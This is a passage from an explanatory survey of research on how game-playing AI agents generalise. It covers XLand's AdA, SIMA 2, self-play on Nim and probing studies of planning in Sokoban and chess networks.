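- the policies of any other players.

The program builds goals from a few relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. For example, a goal might be "Hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere". Hide and seek needs only two goals, with one player trying to see the other, who tries not to be seen. The agent receives its own goal as part of its input, so unlike the CoinRun agents, it does not have to guess the goal from the reward. It earns 1 point for every step when its goal is satisfied.

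Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The researchers therefore kept changing the mix of training tasks as the agents improved, which worked much better than drawing tasks at random. The final agent trained on about 700,000 different games. An agent scored if it satisfied the goal for even a moment. By this modest standard, the final agent scored on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that the team had kept out of training.

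XLand also provides some of the better evidence for cross-task generalisation, because the agent's earlier training made it much faster at learning new tasks. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes of computing, on a single new task. Its score often rose dramatically, whereas agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps often failed completely.

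### Learning a new task without changing the network

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes the next XLand agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA). AdA can improve at an unfamiliar task within minutes while its parameters stay fixed.

The team first added rules to XLand that change what objects do. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come near each other. A generator picks a goal and one to four rules that the player has to trigger in order. It also adds irrelevant objects and dead-end rules that can destroy something the player needs. It may hide some or all of the rules, so the player has to discover them by experiment. The team estimates that at least 10^40 different tasks are possible, and generated 25 billion of them for training.

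The researchers chose among these tasks by estimating regret, the gap between the best possible return on a task and the agent's own. The best possible return is unknown, so they based the estimate on how badly the agent had predicted its future reward. Its prediction errors are small on tasks it has mastered and on tasks where it never scores. Training concentrated on a changing set of tasks with high estimates, and AdA did far better than an agent trained on randomly drawn tasks.

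AdA plays each task several times in a row. Each attempt, or trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world returns to its starting state. The agent's memory carries over between trials and is wiped only when a new task begins. That memory is a transformer that takes in a long record of what the agent has recently seen, done and earned. In training, AdA had between one and six trials at each task, and reward counted in all of them. A policy that tried things out early and used the results later earned more, so training favoured it. After training, the parameters are fixed, but the agent's behaviour still changes as the contents of its memory change.

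In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the player needs. In the first trial or two, AdA tries different combinations and either creates the cube or destroys the objects it needs. In later trials it goes to the right objects and combines them with less and less wasted movement. By the eighth trial it does almost as well as a copy given extra training on the test tasks.

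Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator as the training tasks. They checked that none of the combinations of goal and rules had appeared in training. AdA's score improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. This is much stronger evidence of generalisation than a CoinRun score, because the agent had to work out rules it had not encountered.

### How AdA compared with people, and where it failed

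The researchers also designed 30 tasks by hand to cover situations that people find intuitive, and recruited 100 people to play them. The participants first worked through 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. Each then tried all 30 test tasks, with one to eight trials.

AdA and the participants improved at a similar rate with practice. AdA's median score was higher, but some participants reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore also compared each group with its own best score, and AdA still improved about as quickly as the participants. However, AdA had needed 100 billion steps of training to adapt this quickly, while the participants had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of handling objects. The median also hides failures, since an agent could score zero on 14 of the 30 tasks without affecting it.

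People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Situations like this are extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. AdA still failed after extra training on the 30 test tasks, and after being shown a person's successful attempt, although such demonstrations had helped it with some other tasks. The researchers suggest that such tasks may be too far from AdA's training distribution. AdA did solve one task that the human players did not, which required very precise handling of eight objects on a high plateau.

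AdA also seems to have picked up a small bias of the kind seen in CoinRun. In two otherwise identical tasks, it had to find either a black cube on the left or a yellow cube on the right. With only a few trials, it did worse when the target was the yellow cube, so training had apparently made it prefer black cubes or turning left. One demonstration corrected this.

These failures point to the main limit of the XLand results, which is that a task can be absent from training and still be very similar to the training tasks. The figure of 10^40 counts combinations of three colours, a handful of shapes and a few relations. Colouring ten objects with three colours already gives 3^10, or 59,049, versions of what may be essentially the same puzzle. The 1,000 generated test tasks measure how well AdA performs on new combinations of familiar parts. Only the hand-made tasks give some idea of how it performs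 on anything else, and they all use XLand's objects, physics and controls.

The kind of variety appears to matter as well as the amount. A larger pool of training tasks improved AdA's scores, especially with a larger network. Bauer and colleagues also compared two pools with the same number of tasks, one set entirely in a single empty room and the other spread across thousands of terrains. Enlarging the network beyond a certain size made agents trained in the empty room worse, while agents trained on the varied terrains kept improving with network size. The two sets of agents had also learned from different teacher networks early in training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

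### Leaving the generator: SIMA 2

A game that somebody else designed is a better test of how far an agent can generalise from its training. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) uses this test on an agent that plays commercial video games through the screen, keyboard and mouse. The agent is the closest recent successor to the XLand agents, but it was built differently. AdA learned everything by trial and error, whereas SIMA 2 starts from Gemini, Google's language model, learns mainly from recordings of people playing, and then trains by reinforcement learning.

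SIMA 2 trained on seven commercial games and three research environments, and was then tested on two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, first released in June 2024. In Minecraft it completed tasks of 26 out of 50 types, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, managed only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. In both games SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's.

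These rates were still low, but the tasks were also hard for people new to the games. People who had played video games, but not these two, succeeded in about 19% of first attempts at a selection of the Minecraft tasks and 32% in ASKA. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent is approaching the level of a first-time player, but warns against reading more into the comparison, because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by searching in the wrong places. First attempts also leave out people's main strength, learning quickly, since according to the team a player needs only two or three tasks to learn how such a game works.

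It is hard to say how much of SIMA 2's success comes from training on varied games. Gemini had been trained on text about Minecraft before SIMA 2 played it, which gave the agent knowledge that no XLand agent had. ASKA is a cleaner test because it is so recent. But Gemini's knowledge was not enough by itself. Without the training on games, the version of Gemini inside SIMA 2 succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger version at 7.0%. Both the knowledge and the game training seem necessary. The team did not test a version of Gemini trained on only one game, which would show what the variety adds.

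SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new game without human help. One copy of Gemini proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another copy of Gemini scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 trains on these scores. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, it initially reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter, and eventually on all. Its average score ended up above that of people with several hours' experience of the game. The same model produced both the training scores and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly. A separate check, in which a person gave the instructions, is more reassuring. An agent that had already practised ASKA without human help got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

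Unlike AdA, SIMA 2 adapts to the new game by training on it, which changes its parameters. Some of the benefit still carries over to environments where it has not practised. After practising in realistic city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, SIMA 2 did better on most tasks in natural landscapes.

Training on games left SIMA 2 scoring 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on a set of difficult science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, given how little keyboard and mouse commands resemble the text that Gemini learned from. The results nevertheless provide no evidence that the training on games generalised to these subjects.

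## Self-play on Nim, a game with a known simple solution

Nim has simpler rules than Go, and a short calculation gives the best move in every position. A person can learn the calculation in a few minutes, but programs that learn by self-play do badly once there are more than a few heaps. Nim therefore helps to distinguish problems that are difficult for people from those that are difficult for this kind of learning.

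### The rules and the complete solution

Two players face several heaps of objects, such as matchsticks. On each turn, a player removes one or more objects from a single heap, up to the whole heap. Whoever takes the last object wins.

To see who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and combine them column by column with an operation called exclusive-or. It gives 1 if a column contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The result is the nim-sum, and the player to move can force a win exactly when it is not zero. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the calculation is:

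| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 2, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 5 and a nim-sum of zero.

A player who faces a nim-sum of zero must change exactly one heap. That changes whether the number of ones is odd or even in at least one column, so the opponent gets a nim-sum other than zero. The opponent can then return it to zero by picking a heap with a 1 in the leftmost column that has an odd number of ones, and flipping that heap's digit in every column that has an odd number of ones. The heap gets smaller because its leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0. An empty table has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero takes the last object.

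Europeans had played versions of Nim for about four centuries before the mathematician Charles Bouton published this solution in 1901. The rule is easy to teach, but people do not readily discover it just by playing.

Nim is also important to the theory of impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess and Go are not impartial, because each player has their own pieces. A theorem from the 1930s shows that every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size, provided that the last player to move wins.

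### Training an AlphaZero-style program

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained their own version of AlphaZero on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2026. The five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-heap game adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game adds heaps of 11 and 13.

The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of earlier symbols. It received a 1 for each object still on the table, a 0 for each one removed, and a marker between heaps. Like KataGo's network, it had a policy output and a value output to guide tree search. The search used 50 to 100 visits per move, depending on the number of heaps, and training ran for about 500 rounds.

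Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A "champion" wins from the starting position, if necessary by steering the game into familiar positions, while an "expert" finds the best move in any position that can arise. They measured progress towards the champion level with Elo ratings against earlier versions of the same program. To measure expertise, they used the nim-sum to check whether the network's top-ranked move was a winning one and whether its estimate identified the winner.

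The Elo rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it levelled off after about 420 rounds. The network's top-ranked move was correct much more often than a random move with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven. The table shows how often the network's estimate matched the correct winner. The nim-sum rule gives the share of positions in which the player to move can force a win.

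| Heaps | Possible positions | Wins for the player to move | Accuracy of the network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 92.5% | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 93.6% | about 50% |

A program that called every five-heap position a win would be right 90% of the time, if all positions count equally, because only one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth heap gives a nim-sum of zero, whatever the other four contain. The network's 90% accuracy looks like a success only because Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the level of guessing. The network may not have learned even to call every position a win, because its training games contain about as many positions from the winner's side as from the loser's. The accuracy of its moves is better evidence, and it was only about 40% with five heaps.

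### Millions of visits without finding the move

Individual positions show how little search helped. In the five-heap starting position, the network gave 97.9% probability to the winning move, which takes the whole heap of nine. If the first player instead takes two objects from the heap of seven, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of nine. The network gave 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses.

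The network correctly rated the position after that move as almost certainly lost for the opponent. Yet of the search's more than 4 million visits, only about nine (0.00021%) went to the winning move. The entire game has 3,840 positions, so a program that examined each one once would have found the move.

Search did better in one of the six-heap positions. The four moves the network rated highest all lost, but it gave the top one a probability of only 47.4%, which left more probability for other moves. The search ranked the winning move first by 65,536 visits and selected it with near certainty after 4 million.

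With seven heaps, the program failed on the starting position, although every training game begins there. The network gave all the moves similar probabilities and rated all the resulting positions as roughly even. Three of the moves win, but the search identified none of them after more than 4 million visits.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Each digit of the nim-sum depends on parity, which is whether a column contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose there is a heap of two objects and 100 places that each hold one object or none. The winning move is to take both objects from the heap of two if the number of single objects is even, and just one of them if it is odd. Adding or removing an object in any of the 100 places therefore changes the winning move.

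A player who sees 99 of the 100 places therefore knows nothing about the right move if the last place is equally likely to be full or empty. This is a serious problem for gradient training, which makes small changes to a network's parameters that reduce its errors. In most tasks, a network that has worked out part of the answer does better than chance, so training can build on that part. With parity over random inputs, a network that uses 99 places does no better than one that uses none, so training has almost nothing to build on.

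Seeing only part of the board is much more useful in Go than in Nim, a contrast that Zhou and Riis also draw. Someone who sees half of a Go board can usually say better than chance who is ahead. In Nim, positions that look quite different can have the same nim-sum, such as heaps of 1, 4 and 5, or heaps of 2 and 2. *NIM*, an interactive demonstration of the game from Queen Mary University of London, lists this as one reason why matching patterns on the board to good moves works poorly.

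Self-play adds another difficulty, because the network learns from who actually won each game and not from who should have won. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, gives a formula for a simplified version of the problem. Suppose that each move has a chance ε of handing the win to the other side, independently of the other moves. After L moves, the side that was originally winning still wins with probability

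½ + ½ × (1 − 2ε)^L

A seven-heap game between random players lasts about 16 moves. With an error rate of 1% per move, the side that should win does so 86% of the time. With an error rate of 10%, it wins only 51% of the time, so the results are almost useless for judging the starting position. The program therefore has to play well already to get results that can teach it to play well. This is less of a problem for positions near the end of a game, because few moves remain in which to make a mistake.

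### Two control experiments

To test whether parity was the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate entry for each position. They kept the rest of the five-heap set-up unchanged. The table learned the right move in about 80% of positions, twice as many as the network. So self-play can produce good moves if the program visits enough positions, but the network learns less from the experience.

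The comparison is imperfect, however, because each program creates its own training games, so the table may have been trained on positions that the network learned to avoid. The table also cannot generalise. It succeeded because five-heap Nim is small enough to memorise, and Zhou and Riis did not test a table with more heaps.

In the other experiment, they changed the rules so that one player could take only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with nothing left to take loses, so both should take one object at a time to make their supply last. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

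This rules out a general fault in the program or in how it represented the board. It is weaker evidence about parity in particular, because "take one object" is close to the easiest strategy a game could have. A harder game that did not depend on parity would have been a better comparison.

### Ways to get round the problem

Neural networks can represent parity, and several methods make Nim learnable. An LSTM could in principle keep a running nim-sum as it reads the heaps, which is partly why Zhou and Riis chose one, but their training did not find parameters that do this.

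Riis proves that networks of reasonable size cannot play Nim perfectly as the number of heaps grows if their number of layers is fixed and the range and precision of their parameters do not increase with the size of the board. The proof concerns what happens as the board grows without limit, so it does not explain the failure with seven heaps. It also does not cover an LSTM that takes more steps to read a larger board.

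A player can avoid calculating the whole nim-sum by also looking at the previous position. Suppose a player has just left 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 3. The new nim-sum is the exclusive-or of 5 and 3, which is 6, whatever the other heaps are. The player then needs a heap that gets smaller when combined with 6 by exclusive-or. The 4 becomes 2, and reducing it to 2 leaves 1, 2 and 3, with a nim-sum of zero.

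Riis tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 objects, using a million examples labelled with a perfect player's moves. A network that saw only the current position stayed at about 8% accuracy, while one that also saw the previous position exceeded 99.9%. Both received the heap sizes in binary, so a more convenient encoding is not enough by itself.

This is surprising because a perfect player needs only the current position in Nim. Earlier positions just make the calculation easier. But the trick works only for a player who has already left a nim-sum of zero, so a network that relies on it cannot find the first winning move in an arbitrary position. The training also used correct answers, and Riis does not claim that self-play would produce the same method.

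His other solution uses simulated games to count. If both players always take one object, a game from 3, 4 and 5 lasts 12 moves. That number is even, so the last binary digit of the nim-sum is 0. If they instead take two objects from any heap that has at least two, and otherwise one, the game lasts 7 moves. If they take four from any heap that has at least four, and otherwise one, it lasts 6.

| Objects taken where possible | Moves in the game | Odd or even | Digit of the nim-sum |
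|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | even | ones: 0 |
| 2 | 7 | odd | twos: 1 |
| 4 | 6 | even | fours: 0 |

When the ones digit is 0, as here, an odd number of moves in one of the other games means that the corresponding digit is 1. When the ones digit is 1, an even number does. Three simulated games are therefore enough to find the nim-sum, which is 2, although no single move requires calculating it. In Riis's experiments, a program with several such playing styles correctly classified every position as won or lost. But he built the styles from the known solution, so the program did not discover the rule.

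Kong, Ram and Yu tested AlphaZero on another impartial game, Chomp, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. Players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular chocolate bar and removing it along with everything above and to the right of it. The player left with the poisoned corner loses. AlphaZero played well but not perfectly, even when it was shown earlier positions. Perhaps this is because one bite can change many rows at once, whereas a move in Nim changes only one heap.

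Adding known best moves to the training helped much more. The program then played perfectly throughout its full test games on a 10-by-11 bar, but it still made some mistakes on a 9-by-10 bar. The same addition improved its Connect Four play, but didn't make it perfect. Connect Four is not impartial, so Kong and colleagues also provide evidence that self-play can fall short of perfect play in games without Nim's structure.

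### Nim and other games

One objection is that Nim is an unusually hard test. Few games people care about have a best move that depends on every object on the board in this all-or-nothing way. Queen Mary University of London stressed in *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) that the Nim results do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

Chess contains small problems of this kind, especially in endgames where whoever has to move loses. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that imitates two-heap Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network gave 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But the network correctly rated the position after the winning move as good, and search chose that move after examining a handful of positions. In chess, such problems are usually small enough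 for search to solve.

The experiment was also small. Its main network had a single LSTM layer with a memory of 128 numbers, and at 100 games per round it trained on roughly 50,000 games, about a thousandth as many as KataGo. Zhou and Riis found that adding layers made the results worse, but they did not test transformers or networks designed to ignore the order of the heaps. They say they did not aim to prove that AlphaZero-style programs cannot master Nim. A larger program might well manage seven heaps, perhaps by memorising the 645,120 positions instead of learning the rule.

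The seven-heap result is still good evidence that self-play does not always find a general principle, even when the principle is short and simple. This program never became superhuman, and it could not play well even from the starting position of all its training games. Its failure therefore differs from KataGo's cyclic blind spot, where a very strong program misjudges a rare shape. The result is also not evidence about whether skill at one game transfers to another, because the program had no skill at seven-heap Nim to transfer.

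The five-heap program is more like KataGo. It had learned to open by taking the heap of nine, and it gave the 23 least likely opening moves a combined probability of about 0.2%. One of those moves leads to the position in which a search of 4 million visits failed to find the win. The program's own games would rarely have reached that position, so it would have had little chance to learn it. A player who knew the nim-sum could have found the win without ever having seen the position.

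## Evidence of planning inside networks that play Sokoban and chess

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a trained network plans. The failures described so far might suggest that it does little more than store familiar situations, and a large enough collection of rules of thumb can look like foresight. Several research groups have therefore examined the activations inside networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They found representations of future moves, and altering these representations often changed how the networks played.

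### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train separately to predict something from a network's activations. For example, it might take the 32 numbers a network computes for one square of a board and predict which way a box will leave that square. A linear probe only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it can do very little calculation of its own. If it predicts well, the activations probably already contain the information in an accessible form. As a check, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw board or on the activations of an untrained network, where it should do much worse.

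A probe can accurately read information from a network's activations even if the network does not use that information. Researchers test whether it does with an intervention, in which they change the activations while the network is running and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. They can add the pattern that a probe associates with "push left", set some activations to zero, or copy in activations from a different position.

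### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner that has no target, can make a level unsolvable. The standard training levels have four boxes and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares. The agent earns 10 points for finishing and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 per move.

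The agent in these studies uses a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a convolutional network whose memory holds a set of numbers for each square of the board. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. Unlike KataGo, it has no tree search and no built-in model of how moves change the board, so if it plans, it must have learned to do so by trial and error.

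### Reading and rewriting its plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when they used the agent's activations than when they used the raw board. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had made the moves. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the initial route was blocked.

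The researchers then tried to rewrite the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of attempts. In similar levels with two routes for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of attempts. With random patterns of similar strength, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

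These levels were simple, with 25 designs of each type, each in eight orientations. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard levels that an agent cannot solve greedily. They trained their own copy of the agent for 2 billion steps and used a more precise intervention. The F1 score in the table measures a probe's accuracy, counting both missed and false predictions, and 100% is perfect.

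| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step from each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent often resisted pushes that would have trapped a box against a wall. The best case therefore counts an attempt as a success if the researchers got the agent to make at least one of the three alternative moves without trapping the box.

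The third probe shows why interventions are necessary. It predicts the next box fairly well, yet changing what it reads hardly affects the agent. The box directions, by contrast, both predict and influence what the agent does. The probe could use them to predict pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When the interventions stopped, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

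### Time to think

Bush and colleagues found that the agent's plans improved when they held it still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. An agent that only matched the board to stored responses should not benefit much from seeing the same board for longer. The benefit appeared during training at about the time when the probes began to decode plans reliably.

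In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 experiments, six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 lowered it slightly. Levels with longer solutions benefited more. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time, which could block the way for the other boxes.

The agent had also learned to give itself more time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. While it circled, the F1 score of its plan rose by an average of 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other levels. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Agents trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving replaced many of their circles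 with waiting.

### How the agent builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism in the network's parameters. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, or channels, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

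The network builds a route in several steps:

- It marks squares next to the boxes and targets as possible starts and ends of a route.
- Each pass extends the marks by about a square, usually straight ahead, turning mainly when the way is blocked.
- Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a failed route and erase it, so that another route can grow.
- Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

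Erasing the information that the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The smaller number of channels does not fully explain the smaller drop, since erasing the stored information in 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

Writing directly to the channels also controlled the agent better than the earlier probes had, raising the success rate for the agent's own steps from 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers attribute this to the probes having also put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Some of the failed interventions in the table may therefore reflect faults in the probes, and they don't prove that the agent ignores the information.

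This procedure works on layouts the agent has never seen, so it cannot rely on memorised levels. However, its rule for choosing between routes is only approximately right. Each step lowers the score, so the agent should prefer short routes, but the network does not measure length and picks the route that connects first, which in ordinary levels is usually the shorter one. To separate length from order of connection, the researchers started the agent with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The agent took the longer one. It would hardly ever start a real level in this state, so the error does little harm, but the rule is much like the shortcuts that agents learned in Pong and CoinRun.

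How much of this counts as planning depends on the definition. In 2024 the researchers found no sign that the agent compared the values of several complete plans, and tentatively concluded that it did not search in that sense. The competition between routes that they later found is a crude kind of comparison. They cannot explain everything the agent does. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes its choice of route for no good reason. In one level from the 2024 study, it kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target.

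### Larger levels

The agent was trained only on 10-by-10 grids, including the outer walls, and its final layers work only at that size, so the researchers had to replace them to test it on larger levels. The convolutional part can process a grid of any size, so they attached probes that read the next move at each square and a simple formula that combined the readings into one move. On medium-difficulty 10-by-10 levels, the replacement chose the same move as the original layers 77.9% of the time.

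Without retraining the rest of the network, they tried it on a public collection of levels:

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10 squares in either direction | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| More than 10 in one direction | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| More than 10 in both | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the agent solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. This is generalisation to altered tasks, since the agent had not trained on such distances or so many boxes. The success rate falls steeply with size, but larger levels are also harder for people, and the replacement layers introduce errors. The table therefore does not show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

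The researchers also designed a simpler test, with clearer results, using levels in which the agent pushes boxes along a zigzag corridor. These levels take many moves but little planning. The agent solved them up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however much extra time it had.

The 2025 study found the reason. The marks that make up a route fade as it gets longer, and training had made them only strong enough for small boards. Suppose, for illustration, that each new square keeps 90% of the strength of the one before. After 10 squares the mark still has 35% of its original strength, but after 30 it has only 4%. When the researchers multiplied the parameters that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, the agent solved zigzags up to 25 by 25, and another difficult level enlarged to 40 by 40. Too large an increase caused a new problem. At a factor of 1.4, the plan for a 40-by-40 level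 got stuck in a loop because bad routes no longer faded properly either. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but its detailed results support 1.2.)

So the agent had learned a fairly general way to find routes, but its parameters suited only the distances it had trained on. A person who can follow a corridor for 15 squares can follow it for 16. The agent had not simply memorised small levels, though its score on zigzags might suggest that it had.

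### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether the network looks ahead without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It had learned to imitate the results of searches guided by an earlier network.

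Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. They removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve, to exclude positions where a rule of thumb is enough, and kept only those that Leela got right, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers call these the first, second and third moves. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

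To test this, they made a slightly altered copy of each position, for instance with one piece removed. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations of a single square with those from the altered copy.

They measured the damage in log odds, which for a probability p is

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

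Replacing the activations on the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most damaging replacement on any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The transformer's attention heads move information between squares. The researchers found that one head in layer 12 often moved it from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that single connection between the two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million connections, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

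This is strong evidence that Leela's network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in these puzzles. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary games, because the researchers picked difficult tactical positions that the network had solved. Sacrifices were also overrepresented. The opponent's reply landed on the square the first move had gone to in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker in the other 17%.

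In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh. The head in layer 12 seems to respond to the same pattern of captures whether it begins at the first, third or fifth move, which suggests a reusable mechanism. Cruz also tested positions with two roughly equal first moves. Disturbing the activations for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so it appears to consider more than one continuation.

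But the network treats different kinds of position quite differently. The same head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and more when checkmate is near. Cruz says the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. That distinction may matter less than how widely the mechanism works. The experiments did not test it on modified rules or on positions chosen to be unlike the training games.

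### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of Leela's network into its final move-selecting part, to see what it would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the complete network chose another. The complete network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the paper's figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 were forgotten puzzles.

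They collected 8,648 more puzzles that the network got wrong from a larger source. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The experiments of Jenner and colleagues still gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's own value output was also higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after its chosen move, so the look-ahead had apparently worked.

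Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play too strongly. To test this, they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The preference for safety therefore helps in some positions, so weakening it is not a complete remedy.

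When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have favoured the right answer, so a badly chosen training target was not the cause. The positions had most likely never come up in training. The simplest explanation is that a habit that works in most games carried over to rare positions where it does not. Like KataGo's, this is a failure to generalise to rare situations, although here enough search usually corrects it. The experiments on the cause used only one network, and the researchers have not traced exactly how it produces the preference for safety.

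### Concepts that people can learn, and ladders in Go

If a network had only memorised positions, people could learn little from it beyond those positions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's chess network that grandmasters could learn. They searched for directions in its activations that accounted for a sequence of good moves. They kept only directions that helped another program play and contained information missing from human games, then used each one to select example positions. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook on the kingside, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side.

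Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four found more of its moves the second time, which suggests that the examples shared ideas the grandmasters could apply themselves. The result is weaker evidence about how AlphaZero chooses its moves, because the study had only four participants and compared their scores before and after. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

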